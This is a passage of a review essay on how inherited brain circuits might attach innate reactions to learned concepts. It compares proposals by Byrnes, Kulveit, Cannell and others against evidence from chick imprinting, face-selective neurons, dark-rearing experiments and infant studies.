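The commenter answered that people's concepts need to agree only on what mattered to our ancestors. People who believe in ghosts and people who don't can agree that a dead lion no longer bites. This answers the point about culture well, because a test based on examples can select slightly different concepts in different people and still work. It doesn't answer the point about children. The commenter noted that very young children endanger themselves without apparent fear, as one would expect if they had no concept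 of death yet, but Pope was asking what happens once they have one. If the proposal is right, fear should follow understanding even in a child who has had no frightening experience of death and has not seen adults upset by it. If understanding regularly comes first and fear appears only after such experiences, a trained link is the better explanation. Neither cited a study of when children's fear of death appears.

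### Predictors trained by inherited reactions

Byrnes has developed the most detailed proposal. The 2026 version of *Neuroscience of human social instincts* combines visual detectors in the superior colliculus, learning in the amygdala, and signals from the brainstem that control attention and the rate of learning. The central part of the proposal is the predictor, a learning circuit that forecasts an inherited reaction from the brain's current activity. Asterisk reports that Byrnes expects hundreds or thousands of these predictors, each for a different reaction, such as goosebumps, crying or running away.

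A predictor receives activity from the cortex and elsewhere, called its context, and produces a forecast, called its output. A signal from the inherited circuits, called the supervisor, gives the correct answer. The predictor changes its connections to reduce the error, which is the supervisor's value minus the output.

Here is a minimal version for the spider. Suppose a predictor has just two inputs, "spider seen" and "spider concept", each of which is 1 when active and 0 otherwise. The output is

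y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂,

where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs and w₁ and w₂ are the strengths, or weights, of their connections. After each event, each weight changes by

Δwᵢ = 0.25 × (t − y) × xᵢ,

where 0.25 is the learning rate and t is the target. The target is 1 if the inherited cue detector fires and 0 if it doesn't. Both weights start at 0. The child then meets three scuttling spiders, and on each occasion sees the spider, thinks of it as a spider and sets off the cue detector. After that, people mention spiders three times when there are none about.

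| Event | Output | Error | Weight of "spider seen" afterwards | Weight of "spider concept" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First spider | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Second spider | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Third spider | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.4375 | 0.4375 |
| First mention | 0.4375 | −0.4375 | 0.4375 | 0.328 |
| Second mention | 0.328 | −0.328 | 0.4375 | 0.246 |
| Third mention | 0.246 | −0.246 | 0.4375 | 0.185 |

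After the child has seen three spiders, the concept alone produces a response of 0.4375. Because of the trained link, the child now reacts to the word even when no spider is in view and the cue detector is inactive. But the detector's inactivity also counts as an error, so each false alarm reduces the response by a quarter. After ten mentions, the response to the word is down to about 0.025.

More experience with spiders would not solve this. If the child keeps seeing spiders and hearing about them, the only weights that produce no errors are 1 for "spider seen" and 0 for "spider concept". As the predictor gets better at forecasting the cue detector's output, it responds less to anything except the sight of a spider, which the cue detector already detects on its own.

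Byrnes's remedy is to vary the learning rate. *Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes that a predictor of this kind learns only while the person is paying attention to what they see. During daydreams, memories and imagination, it still produces an output, but its learning rate is zero. In the example, the three mentions would then leave the weight of "spider concept" at 0.4375, and seeing more spiders would raise it towards 0.5.

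This protects the link from idle talk, but not from a child looking closely at a motionless spider. The child is then paying attention to vision while the cue detector is inactive, so the output is 0.875, the error is −0.875, and both weights fall by half, to about 0.219. Pictures of spiders should have the same effect, and so should turning round after a false warning, if the person is still thinking about spiders while looking at the empty floor. The model therefore predicts that looking at harmless spiders weakens the reaction, while talking about them leaves it largely unchanged.

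Another part of the model could make the link last longer. Byrnes proposes that the inherited circuits sometimes use the predictor's output as their own output, so that predicting a fright produces one, like a self-fulfilling prophecy. If that reaction also serves as the supervisor that trains the predictor, it matches the prediction, so the error is zero and the predictor doesn't unlearn the link. Without some limit, a mistaken fear would last forever.

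*Symbol grounding & human social instincts* describes how the inherited circuits might overrule a prediction, using the example of a small child who meets a stranger. Detectors for the sight, sound and smell of an adult produce fear by default, and a predictor learns to predict fear in response to this person. Then the stranger stays, plays and does no harm. Other inherited circuits respond to the lack of danger by calming the child. The predictor learns from the calm, and the child is relaxed at the next meeting.

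Byrnes's model also relies on attention to determine which concepts get linked. Suppose someone is daydreaming about Taylor Swift when a spider scuttles past. If the predictor used whatever was in the cortex, it would learn to react to Taylor Swift. In the model, the cue detector turns the person's eyes and attention to the spider, which pushes out the daydream before much learning happens. This excludes thoughts unrelated to the scene, but it is less effective at excluding other things in view, such as a friend the spider has landed on.

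The variable learning rate is essential to the proposal but has the least biological support. Byrnes lists several ways the brain might vary the rate, including a signal carried by the chemical acetylcholine, and says he does not know which is right. He regards the cue detectors and predictors as solid and is fairly confident about attention and learning rates. Researchers could test the predictors by blocking the inherited reaction's teaching signal while an animal learns about a danger. If the animal still acquired a normal reaction to the learned cue, that would count against Byrnes's claim that the signal trains the predictors.

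Birdsong offers some support for the more general idea that inherited reward can depend on something learned. A young songbird memorizes an older bird's song and then practises it thousands of times. According to Asterisk, dopamine neurons in its brain respond to whether each note moves closer to the memorized song or further from it. The song isn't encoded in the bird's genes, yet it determines what the bird finds rewarding. However, the bird is still comparing sounds, which are much simpler than a concept like respect.

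### Reading another person's feelings

For Rita's insult, the brain needs an equivalent of the cue detector, but no simple visual pattern means "she thinks I'm stupid". Byrnes proposes that the inherited circuits detect what another person feels by briefly using the brain's representations of its own feelings.

*Neuroscience of human social instincts* proposes that inherited detectors for faces, voices and ways of walking switch on a signal that a person is present. Predictors later allow the thought of a person to switch it on too. The signal turns attention away from one's own body for a fraction of a second, so the cortex's representations of feelings can settle on whatever fits the rest of the scene, which at that moment is about the other person. If that person looks stressed, the representation of stress becomes active. A predictor that has learned from one's own stress responds to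 it, and the inherited circuits receive this stress signal together with the signal that a person is present. They can treat the combination as "someone else is stressed".

A brain would need at least two predictors of stress for this. Suppose the observer's tyrannical boss, Zoe, arrives in an excellent mood. A predictor that uses visual information has learned to associate her arrival with stress, so it forecasts stress for the observer. A predictor that uses only representations of feelings responds to her apparent good mood. This second predictor must learn only when the observer is attending to their own body. Otherwise the false-alarm problem returns, because every stressed colleague who left the observer calm would train the predictor to ignore other people's stress.

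Byrnes then adds an inherited variable that runs from enemy to friend. Another person's pleasure is rewarding when the variable is on the friendly side, which gives compassion, and unpleasant when it is on the hostile side, which gives spite. The same circuit could also make a person want to be liked. It activates strongly when someone makes eye contact with the person or says "hey" to them, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about them. Over time, the person's brain learns to seek situations in which others feel pleasure while thinking about that person. This would give the person something close to a desire for status, without any inherited circuit that represents status.

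This proposal would reach one of the concepts on Turner's list. It predicts that inherited social reactions should respond directly to what other people seem to feel, and only indirectly to what they see or believe. For example, the hypothalamus can't use the information that Zoe is looking at a saxophone, because it has no inherited response to saxophones. An inborn reaction to another person's beliefs, with no feeling involved, would count against the theory. Byrnes also suggests searching directly for the signal that a person is present, by starting from the brainstem's face detector and following its connections.

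The evidence so far is thin. Byrnes calls the specific social circuits speculative and judges them largely by everyday experience. He used to think that people crave admiration from those they admire, but now thinks they crave it from those whose company feels important or intimidating, because that fits experience better. Choosing a hypothesis this way is reasonable, but it is a weak test. He also cites experiments in which rats help other rats, but concedes that his circuit isn't needed to explain them, since the helpers might simply find a happy squeak rewarding to hear.

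### Binding through bodily signals

Byrnes's predictors learn from signals that the inherited circuits send within the brain. In Kulveit's proposal, much of the teaching comes through interoception. In his example, a person's cortex recognizes a lion, older circuits respond by releasing chemicals that change the state of the body, and the cortex senses the change. The cortex learns to predict its inputs, including this one. Kulveit concludes that concepts that matter for survival are tied to the older circuits from the start, because the cortex forms them partly to predict what those circuits will do.

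So far this explains expectations but not wants. Kulveit connects the two using active inference, a theory associated with the neuroscientist Karl Friston. In the theory's simplest form, the brain predicts its inputs and tries to reduce the difference between them and its predictions. It can do this by changing the prediction or by acting to change the input. Someone who expects milk in the fridge and finds none will normally just stop expecting it.

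Now suppose that one prediction cannot change. The brain predicts a body temperature of 37°C and senses 36.5°C. It cannot remove the error by changing the prediction, so the person has to shiver, put on a coat or move nearer the fire. A fixed prediction therefore works as a goal. In Kulveit's example, genes fix the prediction "not hungry". Older circuits already determine what counts as hunger, so genes need no access to learned concepts such as kitchens, shops and recipes. The cortex learns about these because they help to keep the prediction true.

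This works well for food, where the body measures the thing that matters. Kulveit also applies it to sex and love of family, but with little detail. One participant in the discussion accepted his account of evolutionary history but couldn't see how bodily signals make love of family easier to specify. Suppose a child feels calm near its mother and genes fix the prediction "calm". The child will learn to seek her out. But a warm bath may produce the same calm, and nothing in the fixed prediction favours the mother over the bath. To explain why people grieve for a particular person, the theory needs a bodily signal that only close relationships produce, or another process that ties the goal to an individual.

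Byrnes raises a related difficulty in a footnote to *Neuroscience of human social instincts*. The cortex already learns to predict bodily arousal, among other inputs, so he asks why the brain would need a separate predictor for it. He answers that the cortex's internal variables have no fixed labels. A pattern in the cortex may predict a racing heart well, but the hypothalamus cannot use the prediction unless it arrives on a line with a known meaning. If Byrnes is right, Kulveit's account requires both a cortex that learns to predict the body and a return path from the learned pattern to the older circuits. Kulveit assumes this path in the comments but does not explain how it forms.

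Kulveit said anyone can check his account by thinking about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon and noticing the body's response. This response shows only that a concept can trigger an inherited reaction, because Byrnes's predictors or a direct pointer would also produce it.

To tell the proposals apart, researchers have to interfere with signals from the body. If Kulveit is right, a person or animal that cannot sense bodily changes should have trouble attaching emotional force to new concepts. Links formed before the loss might last for a while, because the cortex has already learned the predictions. Normal learning without bodily signals would be evidence against his proposal, although its supporters could reply that the cortex also receives signals from the hypothalamus that never pass through the body. Counting those signals as interoception would make the proposal fit the result,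 but it would also make it almost the same as Byrnes's. Later sections describe relevant experiments on animals and patients.

### Motives that choose what the brain learns from

The proposals above try to explain how a reaction gets attached to a concept that the brain has already formed or is about to form. Genes could also influence which concepts form by controlling what a young animal looks at, approaches and does. Leopold and Averbeck (2022) argue in *Self-tuition as an essential design feature of the brain* that vertebrate brains depend on this. They describe the hypothalamus as the tutor of the telencephalon, the large forward part of the brain that includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala.

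The hypothalamus drives a newborn to act, and inherited sensory preferences direct the action towards certain things. Experience of those things trains the telencephalon. As the telencephalon becomes more skilled, it takes over the direction of behaviour, including the choice of what to explore and learn from next. A newborn mammal, for example, suckles because of circuits in the hypothalamus and an inborn response to its mother's scent. Suckling keeps it alive, and it also learns the smells of its mother and siblings during the hours it spends close to them. That knowledge later supports social bonds, rivalries and the choice of mates.

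The case of faces is closer to Turner's argument. A circuit in the superior colliculus may make infants look at face-like patterns, which gives the cortex a lot of practice with faces. Leopold and Averbeck report that genes seem to determine where the cortex's face regions lie, but that these regions work normally only after experience with faces. The brain appears to learn an average face and to represent each individual face by how it differs from that average. Because almost every infant gets this practice, people may represent faces more similarly than Turner's argument assumes.

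In the simplest version of self-tuition, the hypothalamus trains the telencephalon entirely through behaviour and needs no direct connection to it. Leopold and Averbeck think the real arrangement is more complicated. They describe pathways through which the hypothalamus influences the amygdala and hippocampus, and suggest that it works with the dopamine system to signal when an action has satisfied a need. Those connections matter because experience alone can give a child a detailed knowledge of faces without making the child care about any of them. Their article synthesises other people's findings, and they say that researchers know little about when particular hypothalamic circuits become active in early life. Self-tuition would be in doubt if animals developed normal expertise after an experimenter suppressed the inherited motive without replacing the lost experience. The expertise should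 still develop if the experimenter replaced that experience by other means.

Ullman, Harari and Dorfman (2012), in *From simple innate biases to complex visual concepts*, built a computer model that shows how much one simple bias can help a learner. The model had to learn to recognize hands from unlabelled videos of people doing everyday things. Hands are difficult to recognize because they change shape constantly and take up little of the picture. The team's summary, *From Innate Biases to Complex Visual Concepts*, explains that looking for anything that moves doesn't help much, because only a small proportion of moving regions may be hands.

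The model instead detects "mover" events, in which a moving patch of the image touches a stationary patch and the stationary patch then moves or changes. Detecting one requires no knowledge of hands or even of objects. A rolling ball that knocks over a cup would count, but in a video of people at home the mover is usually a hand. The model treats each mover as a presumed example of a hand and learns what it looks like. It then tracks the hand as the hand moves away, to learn its other shapes, and learns where hands appear in relation to arms and shoulders. This lets the model learn unfamiliar hand shapes by using the arm to locate the hand, and unfamiliar postures by recognizing a familiar hand.

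Harari (2012) reports in his doctoral thesis on the same work, *Using Motion and Internal Supervision in Object Recognition*, that after a few rounds the model performed almost as well as one trained on the same videos with correct labels. General methods for finding objects, such as picking out conspicuous regions, did not discover hands from large amounts of data. Harari also tried teaching the model from views of a person's own hands, but this worked less well and did not carry over to hands handling objects.

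The model also used movers to learn where people are looking. People tend to look at an object just before and as they touch it, so at the start of each mover event the model learned to associate the image of the person's face with the direction of the contact. It could then judge the gaze of people it had never seen, with an accuracy approaching that of adults under similar conditions. A simple cue about one thing touching another and the ability to find faces were enough for the model to learn gaze direction, even though gaze direction is not an object and no patch of the image has its shape. This does not test Cannell's chains, because the model learned gaze directly from the movers, without using its learned concept of a hand.

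The programmers gave the model some help. They built in a working face detector, reasoning that infants can find faces before they follow gaze, and they chose the mover rule knowing what they wanted it to find. The model forms concepts in a usable place, because the teaching signal trains a particular detector whose output is known in advance. But it doesn't assign value to hands or gaze, so other circuits would have to link these concepts to reward.

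Infants do seem to learn some of this from simple regularities. *Infants Learn to Follow Gaze in Stages* tested a prediction from a different model, a robot built by Nagai and colleagues. It found that infants' accuracy depends on whether the gaze shifts horizontally or vertically. Theories in which infants follow gaze because they understand other people's intentions don't predict this difference. The result favours low-level learning in general but does not show that infants use movers. A better test would compare children who differ in how often they see hands move things. If children who rarely see this learned about hands and gaze just as early, movers could not be the main teaching signal.

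Having one concept early can make the next much easier to learn. Treger and Ullman (2025), in *Concepts Learned Visually by Infants Can Contribute to Visual Learning and Understanding*, trained two networks to predict whether an actor in a sequence of pictures would go left or right. Animate actors, such as people, followed the object they had approached before, even when it had changed places. Inanimate actors, such as suitcases, went back to the same location. One network also received a label for whether each actor was animate, without any information about what the label meant.

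With 320 training examples, the network given the label was always right after 100 passes through the data, while the other was right about 80% of the time after 1,000. Four times as many examples raised the second network's accuracy only to 87%. On actors absent from the training data, the network with the label was again always right, compared with 65% for the other. Guessing would give 50%. The label predicted behaviour perfectly, which no inherited cue for living things is likely to do, so these figures are an upper limit on what an early concept could contribute. They still suggest that genes could influence later concepts considerably by ensuring that a few useful ones come first.

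### What each proposal predicts

| Proposal | What genes supply | What it predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy matching (Cannell) | A crude detector and a critical period | Early substitutes redirect an attachment; the attachment survives loss of the detector later | Late substitutes work as well as early ones, or the attachment fades without the detector |
| Specification by examples (a commenter on Turner's post) | Cases that the concept must fit | An aversion appears as soon as a child understands the concept | The aversion appears only after frightening experiences or other people's reactions |
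| Predictors (Byrnes) | Cue detectors, reactions, teaching signals and control of attention and learning rates | Harmless sightings weaken a learned fear more than talk does; social reactions track other people's feelings | Normal learning while the teaching signal is blocked, or an inborn reaction to another person's beliefs |
| Interoceptive binding (Kulveit) | Circuits that regulate the body, and fixed predictions about its state | New concepts gain little emotional force without signals from the body | Normal emotional learning without those signals |
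| Self-tuition (Leopold and Averbeck) | Motives and sensory preferences that select experiences | Supplying the experience by other means makes up for a missing motive | Normal expertise without either the motive or the experience |
| Learning from movers (Ullman and colleagues) | A detector for one thing moving another | Children who seldom see hands move objects learn about hands and gaze late | Those children learn about both at the usual age |

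## Animals raised without the relevant experience

A chick hatched and kept in darkness cannot have learned what a hen looks like. If it runs towards a stuffed hen rather than a box the first time it sees either, visual learning did not produce the preference. Controlled rearing, the modern form of Lorenz and Tinbergen's deprivation experiment, relies on this reasoning.

This design is more informative when a behaviour survives than when it disappears. If the behaviour survives, the animal did not need the missing experience. If it disappears, the animal may have had no chance to learn it, but the deprivation may also have damaged a working circuit. Roy and colleagues describe such damage in ferrets, whose visual neurons respond most strongly to lines of a particular tilt, even in animals raised in the dark. Stitching both eyelids shut can degrade this selectivity, so a researcher who tested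 only animals with stitched eyelids might wrongly conclude that it is learned.

Removing every relevant experience is also hard. According to the review article *Visual Imprinting in Birds* (2019), ducklings can learn to prefer their own species' maternal call after hatching only if they heard the calls of duck embryos before hatching. Ducklings also became attached to a chicken's maternal call if they had bodily contact with others, but not if they were raised alone. An experimenter who controlled only what the birds heard after hatching would have missed the effects of both embryo calls and touch.

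Researchers can misread a well-run experiment when they expect a certain answer. In the 1930s the psychologist Donald Hebb reared rats in total darkness and then trained them to tell patterns apart. He reported that they learned in the same way as normal rats, which suggested that the perception of form is inborn. Brown (2020) recounts in *Donald O. Hebb and the Organization of Behavior* that when Hebb re-examined his figures nine years later, he saw that the dark-reared rats had needed six times as many trials as normal rats to distinguish horizontal from vertical stripes, and twice as many to distinguish an upright triangle from an inverted one. He had concentrated on what the rats perceived after learning, when the two groups were much alike, and had overlooked the difference in learning speed. He blamed this oversight on the nativist ideas he held at the time.

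Hebb's second interpretation is better, but the delay does not prove that rats learn to see shapes. Their visual systems might have deteriorated in the dark, or might have needed light to finish maturing. The dark-reared rats judged brightness and size as well as the others, so the light had not simply bewildered them. A third group, raised in diffuse light with nothing to look at, would have helped test these explanations.

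Chicks avoid much of this difficulty because they can walk soon after hatching. Researchers can test them after hours or days of darkness instead of weeks, which leaves less time for damage.

### What chicks approach before they have seen anything

In 1988 Mark Johnson and Gabriel Horn gave chicks raised in the dark a choice between a stuffed jungle fowl hen (a bird like the chicken's wild ancestor) and other objects. *The Evolution of Social Orienting* (Rosa Salva, Farroni and colleagues, 2011) summarizes the results. The chicks preferred the hen to a red box and to a box covered with small scraps of hen pelt, which had the right colours and texture but no hen shape. They did not prefer the intact hen to one whose parts the experimenters had reassembled wrongly, or to a hen's head mounted on a box. Johnson and Horn concluded that the head region attracted the chicks. A stuffed duck and a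 stuffed polecat, which is a predator, were as attractive as the hen.

Much of that conclusion rested on comparisons in which the chicks showed no preference, and a small experiment can easily miss a real preference. *Unlearned visual preferences for the head region in domestic chicks* (Rosa-Salva, Mayer and Vallortigara, 2019) therefore tested the head directly. The researchers put each chick in a running wheel between two stuffed animals and counted the wheel's turns in each direction for half an hour.

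| Choice | Chicks tested | Chicks that ran further towards the first | Average share of running towards the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hen or scrambled hen | 12 | 10 | 63% |
| Whole chick or scrambled chick | 10 | 8 | 60% |
| Duck with its wings covered or duck with its head covered | 11 | 10 | 66% |
| Polecat with its trunk covered or polecat with its head covered | 14 | 7 | 50% |

The duck result is the most informative, because the two ducks differed mainly in whether the head was visible. The groups were small, though, and the preferences were moderate. Even the chicks choosing between ducks did about a third of their running towards the less attractive one. The polecat's head had no measurable effect. Rosa-Salva and colleagues suggest that an inborn response to predators may have cancelled the attraction, but they consider the question unresolved.

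These chicks did need one kind of experience. About a day after the chicks hatched, the researchers played them fragments of rhythmic music in the dark, in four 45-minute sessions. Earlier work had found that the preference for a hen emerges only after some stimulation of this kind, though handling or exercise also works. Music contains no information about what a hen looks like, so the experience was permissive, meaning it allowed the preference to emerge but can't have taught it.

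*Faces are special for newly hatched chicks* (Rosa Salva and Vallortigara, 2010) found that two-day-old chicks with no experience of facial features prefer schematic faces, and that the eye region is crucial. The preference does not depend on whether more of the features are in the upper half of the picture, which rules out a general liking for top-heavy patterns. Rosa Salva and colleagues also showed that chicks approached a photograph of a human face rather than visual noise with the same colours and the same mixture of coarse and fine detail. Since a wild chick has no obvious use for recognizing people, the most likely explanation is a detector for a very rough arrangement, such as three dark blobs on an oval.

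Kobylkov and Vallortigara (2024), in *Face detection mechanisms*, report that tortoise hatchlings that have never seen a face also prefer face-like patterns. Tortoises do not look after their young, so the preference can't exist only to lead hatchlings to their mother. It may be much older than maternal care, or it may help hatchlings notice other animals in general.

Chicks are also drawn to the way animals move. Vallortigara, Regolin and Marconato (2005), in *Visually Inexperienced Chicks Exhibit Spontaneous Preference for Biological Motion Patterns*, filmed a walking hen and reduced it to 13 points of light on its main joints. They then tested each of 765 dark-hatched chicks once, for six minutes, in a runway with a different moving display at each end. Most comparisons used 95 chicks. The chicks preferred dots moving like the walking hen to the same dots rotating as a rigid object, and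 to dots moving at random.

The researchers then shifted each dot of the hen to a slightly different position without changing how the dot moved. To a human observer, the scrambled display no longer looked like a hen but still looked vaguely alive. The chicks liked the scrambled hen, the original hen and a walking cat equally. Vallortigara and colleagues think the chicks respond to semi-rigid movement, in which some points stay a fixed distance apart while others do not, as happens when an animal with a skeleton walks. The preference doesn't need to exclude cats, because the first large animal a chick meets is usually its mother.

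Some inherited preferences are more specific. Göth and Evans (2004, *Social responses without early experience*) found that young Australian brush-turkeys with no early social experience gather with others of their species in response to particular movements and to colour at short wavelengths. Zanon, Lemaire and colleagues (2024, *Innate sensitivity to face-to-face biological motion*) found that visually inexperienced female chicks preferred two point-light hens facing each other to two hens back to back, while males had no preference. The females' preference is harder to explain as a response to a single blob or movement, because it depends on how two figures are positioned relative to each other. It still doesn't show that the chicks understood that the hens were interacting, since a circuit that responds to two things oriented towards a common point might produce the same choice.

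### How imprinting attaches a reaction to one object

A preference for heads and walking movements would lead a chick to any hen, or even to a cat. Imprinting narrows the preference to one individual. *Attraction to Motion* (2005) describes Lorenz's discovery that incubator-hatched goslings became attached to the first moving thing they saw within 36 hours of birth. In a famous case, this was Lorenz's boots. In laboratories, chicks imprint on coloured balls and illuminated boxes.

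Attachment to balls and boxes is a problem for Byrnes's sketch of a gosling, whose detector responds to anything vaguely like a mother, because a ball has no face and does not walk. Either the detector accepts almost any conspicuous object, or exposure alone is enough and the preferences for faces and animal movement only make attachment to a mother more likely. The second possibility fits the chick experiments better, because the chicks had clear preferences but could still become attached to objects without the preferred features.

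Byrnes's sketch also has learning stop at a fixed hour. *Visual Imprinting in Birds* describes a sensitive period that usually lasts several days, varies a good deal, and can end because the chick has imprinted. A chick's preference can still change after that, although the chick avoids unfamiliar objects and so appears to have stopped learning. Experimenters imprinted chicks on a green or a blue ball, then reversed the preference by keeping them with the other colour for a long time. In a later experiment of this kind, chicks that spent three days in isolation after the second object went back to preferring the first.

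Cannell's proxy matching implies that early substitutes should have more effect than late ones. They do, in that the first attachment tends to return, although late substitutes can override it for a while. The kind of substitute also matters. In the studies that Rosa Salva and colleagues survey, chicks imprinted on a red box shifted their preference to a stuffed hen when they later spent time with one, but chicks that met the hen first did not shift to the box.

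The experiments don't support Cannell's further idea that the learned representation replaces the detector. A chick's memory of its imprinting object depends on a small region in the roof of the forebrain called the intermediate and medial mesopallium, or IMM. Chicks whose IMM was surgically removed lost their learned preferences for coloured boxes and cylinders, but their preference for a stuffed hen only weakened. They could still learn to distinguish two objects in another task, so they could still see the difference. The inherited preference evidently continues alongside the learned one and can even be stronger. In one study, chicks that had imprinted on a box preferred a stuffed hen a day later.

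Chicks that become attached to boxes are also partial evidence that an attachment would survive the loss of the inherited detectors. A box presumably never activated a detector for faces or walking, so the attachment cannot depend on continued reward from such a detector.

How could an inherited approach reaction find the memory of a particular box? One model in *Visual Imprinting in Birds* does it with three layers of simple units:

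1. Analysis units respond to features such as colour, shape and size. Each has a modifiable connection to every recognition unit.
2. The recognition units fluctuate at random before training. When the chick first sees the box, whichever recognition unit happens to be most active captures the incoming signals and suppresses the others.
3. Connections strengthen when the units at both ends are active. They weaken when the receiving unit is active and the sending unit is not.
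4. The recognition units connect in the same modifiable way to executive units, which control approach and withdrawal. The captured unit thereby gains control of approach.
5. A separate path runs straight from analysis to the executive units. It allows inherited preferences to operate before the chick has learned anything.

Nobody could predict from the model's design which recognition unit will come to represent the box, but the approach reaction still becomes connected to that unit because the connection depends on activity. The trained link solves a small version of Turner's problem. The model reproduces many of the behavioural results, but researchers have not thoroughly tested whether a chick's brain works this way.

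Recordings from the IMM suggest that no fixed set of neurons within the region stores the memory. When experimenters gently disturbed chicks every half hour for six hours after training, which prevented continuous sleep, neurons that had responded to the imprinting object stopped responding and others started. The next day the chicks showed no sign of having imprinted. When experimenters disturbed chicks' sleep only after those six hours, the responses had stabilized by the next day and the attachment remained. Genes may thus determine which part of the forebrain stores the attachment, but not which neurons.

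A 2016 experiment by Martinho and Kacelnik, described in the same review, weakens Turner's objection that imprinting involves no abstract concept. They exposed ducklings for about 30 minutes to a two-part object. For some ducklings the parts had the same shape or colour, and for others they differed. The ducklings then chose between two new objects, one with matching parts and one with mismatched parts, and they tended to follow the one that showed the relation they had seen before. Their inherited following reaction had become attached to sameness or difference rather than to the appearance of any one object. But sameness and difference are still relations between two visible things, and much less abstract than being cheated or losing status.

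### Faces in the brains of inexperienced animals

Chicks' behaviour shows that they can detect something face-like without practice, but not how their brains do it. In *Innate face-selectivity in the brain of young domestic chicks*, Kobylkov, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2024) recorded from 540 neurons in the caudolateral nidopallium, a forebrain area that combines information from several senses and helps sort objects into categories. The week-old chicks had never seen a face, because their cages did not reflect and the experimenter wore a black mask. They watched a blank head shape on which dots appeared for half a second, arranged either as two eyes above a beak or in some other way.

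Of the 540 neurons, 43 responded differently to the upright face than to each of the six main comparison patterns. Another 39 responded distinctively to the beak alone. When the researchers shuffled the trial labels, about 20 neurons passed the face test by chance, so perhaps half of the 43 are false positives. The count by itself is therefore modest evidence for face neurons.

The combined activity of the neurons is more convincing evidence. A computer program that used the 43 neurons identified the upright face correctly in 42% of trials, compared with 9% for guessing among the 11 pictures. That figure is somewhat inflated because the researchers had chosen these neurons for their response to the face. A program that used all the recorded neurons was right in 24% of trials, still well above chance. Without the face neurons, the program could not distinguish an upright face from an inverted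 one.

This learning area of the forebrain contains information about faces before the chick has seen one, though the face may be detected at an earlier stage of processing. For about a third of the 43 neurons, the longest period of selective response began only after the picture had disappeared, which suggests that they are involved in what the chick does with the information. Mayer, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2019) found in *Selective response of the nucleus taeniae of the amygdala* that a stuffed hen also activates part of the amygdala in visually inexperienced chicks. An inherited detector thus seems able to influence the kind of region where Byrnes thinks trained links form.

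Monkeys are closer to humans, but the evidence from them is less clear. Adult monkeys have patches of cortex in which most neurons respond to faces. In 2008 Sugita reported on Japanese macaques that had spent several months without seeing a face. According to *Face processing in animal models*, they still preferred to look at faces, whether human or monkey. After a period of seeing only human faces or only monkey faces, their preference shifted towards the kind they had seen.

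Arcaro and colleagues (2017) also kept monkeys from seeing faces from birth, but they scanned the monkeys' brains. According to Kobylkov and Vallortigara, the face patches did not form. This conflicts with Sugita's result less than it seems to, because an animal might use a simple detector to look at faces long before its cortex has a region for them. The normally reared monkeys in Arcaro's study looked at faces before their face patches had appeared.

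The deprived monkeys showed no interest in faces, which contradicts Sugita's finding. Kobylkov and Vallortigara suggest that long deprivation may have made these monkeys' brains and behaviour abnormal. But Sugita's monkeys also went months without seeing faces and kept their preference, so long deprivation can't be the whole explanation unless the two groups differed in some other way. Rhesus macaques tested at three weeks old, also without experience of faces, behaved as if they had a rough early representation of them. Together, these results make an inherited preference in monkeys likely, but much less certain than in chicks. The deprived monkeys' lack of face patches is better evidence that the cortex needs experience of faces to develop those patches, although it too could partly reflect damage.

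Arcaro and Livingstone offer an explanation that requires no inherited face detector. A newborn monkey's visual cortex already has a map of the visual field, with neighbouring areas responding to neighbouring parts of the field. Monkeys look straight at faces, so faces usually fall in the centre of the field. The part of the cortex that represents the centre also happens to respond well to features of faces, such as curves. Seeing faces would therefore train roughly the same part of the cortex in every monkey. Kobylkov and Vallortigara object that evolution may have given this part of the cortex these properties because faces are important. Even then, genes would make the location of the face region predictable without describing a face. The map explains the chicks' behaviour less well, because they distinguish upright from inverted faces with the same curves and detail.

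If primates have a separate inherited face detector, it is usually thought to be in the superior colliculus. Neurons there respond more to face-like patterns than to scrambled ones, and quickly enough to suggest that the cortex is not involved. But they respond equally to upright and inverted faces, so Kobylkov and Vallortigara consider it premature to call the responses specific to faces. The speed is also only indirect evidence, because a fast signal from the visual cortex could contribute. Byrnes's account of social instincts gives the superior colliculus a large role in detecting people, but the evidence for that role is weaker than the evidence for the looking behaviour it is meant to explain.

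### Which kinds of access the experiments support

Good evidence supports inborn cue detectors. Inexperienced animals respond to rough arrangements of features and to patterns of movement. In a few cases researchers know something about the circuit, such as the dedicated pathway zebrafish larvae use to respond to small moving prey. These detectors can be more sophisticated than the word "cue" suggests, as the facing hens show, but they also respond to many things other than the one that matters, which for a chick is its mother.

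Imprinting is a clear example of a trained link, and it probably uses neurons that genes did not specify. It happens early, it needs little more than exposure, and what the animal learns can be as abstract as a relation between two shapes. This makes Kulveit's and Byrnes's general claim more plausible, but imprinting is a specialized form of learning about things an animal can see, and these experiments do not show that it extends to situations the animal cannot see.

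It is harder to rule out that chicks have an inborn concept of an animal. Inexperienced chicks are attracted not only to faces and walking movements but also to objects that start moving by themselves, change speed, or point in the direction they are travelling. They might have an inborn concept of an animal and recognize animals by all these signs, or several separate detectors might trigger the same approach reaction. The second explanation is simpler and more easily accounts for negative results. For example, *Naïve chicks do not prefer objects with stable body orientation* found that chicks did not favour an object that kept its front and back constant, as animals do. A better test would be whether one sign leads a chick to expect another. If a chick had only seen a plain box start moving by itself and was then surprised that the box had no face, separate detectors would not explain its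 surprise.

This method cannot test for direct pointers, because an animal raised without the relevant experience has not learned the concept that a pointer would refer to. To test for one, researchers would have to let animals learn the same concept in different ways, prevent any event that could train the reaction, and see whether the reaction appears anyway.

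## What human newborns and infants respond to

Researchers can't raise children in darkness, so they can't remove experience as thoroughly in human infants as they can in chicks. They test babies very early instead, but even a two-day-old has seen a parent's face at close range, and a six-month-old has watched faces, hands and moving objects for months. A baby's response is also harder to interpret than a chick's, because a newborn can't walk towards the thing it prefers.

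### What looking, reaching and pupils measure

Most infant studies measure where a baby looks and for how long. In preferential looking, the experimenter shows two things side by side and compares how long the baby looks at each. In habituation, the experimenter repeats an event until the baby loses interest and then changes something. If the baby looks longer again, it has noticed the change. But a baby may look longer at something because it is attractive, unfamiliar, easy to see or unexpected, and researchers can't tell which from looking time alone.

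Older babies can choose between two objects by reaching for one. This is closer to a preference in the ordinary sense, but each baby usually makes only one choice, so a small study can produce a lopsided result by chance.

Pupils widen in dim light and when a person is aroused, whether the arousal is pleasant or unpleasant. *Human eyes with dilated pupils induce pupillary contagion in infants* notes that the pupils of 6- and 12-month-olds widen when the children watch another infant express positive or negative emotion.

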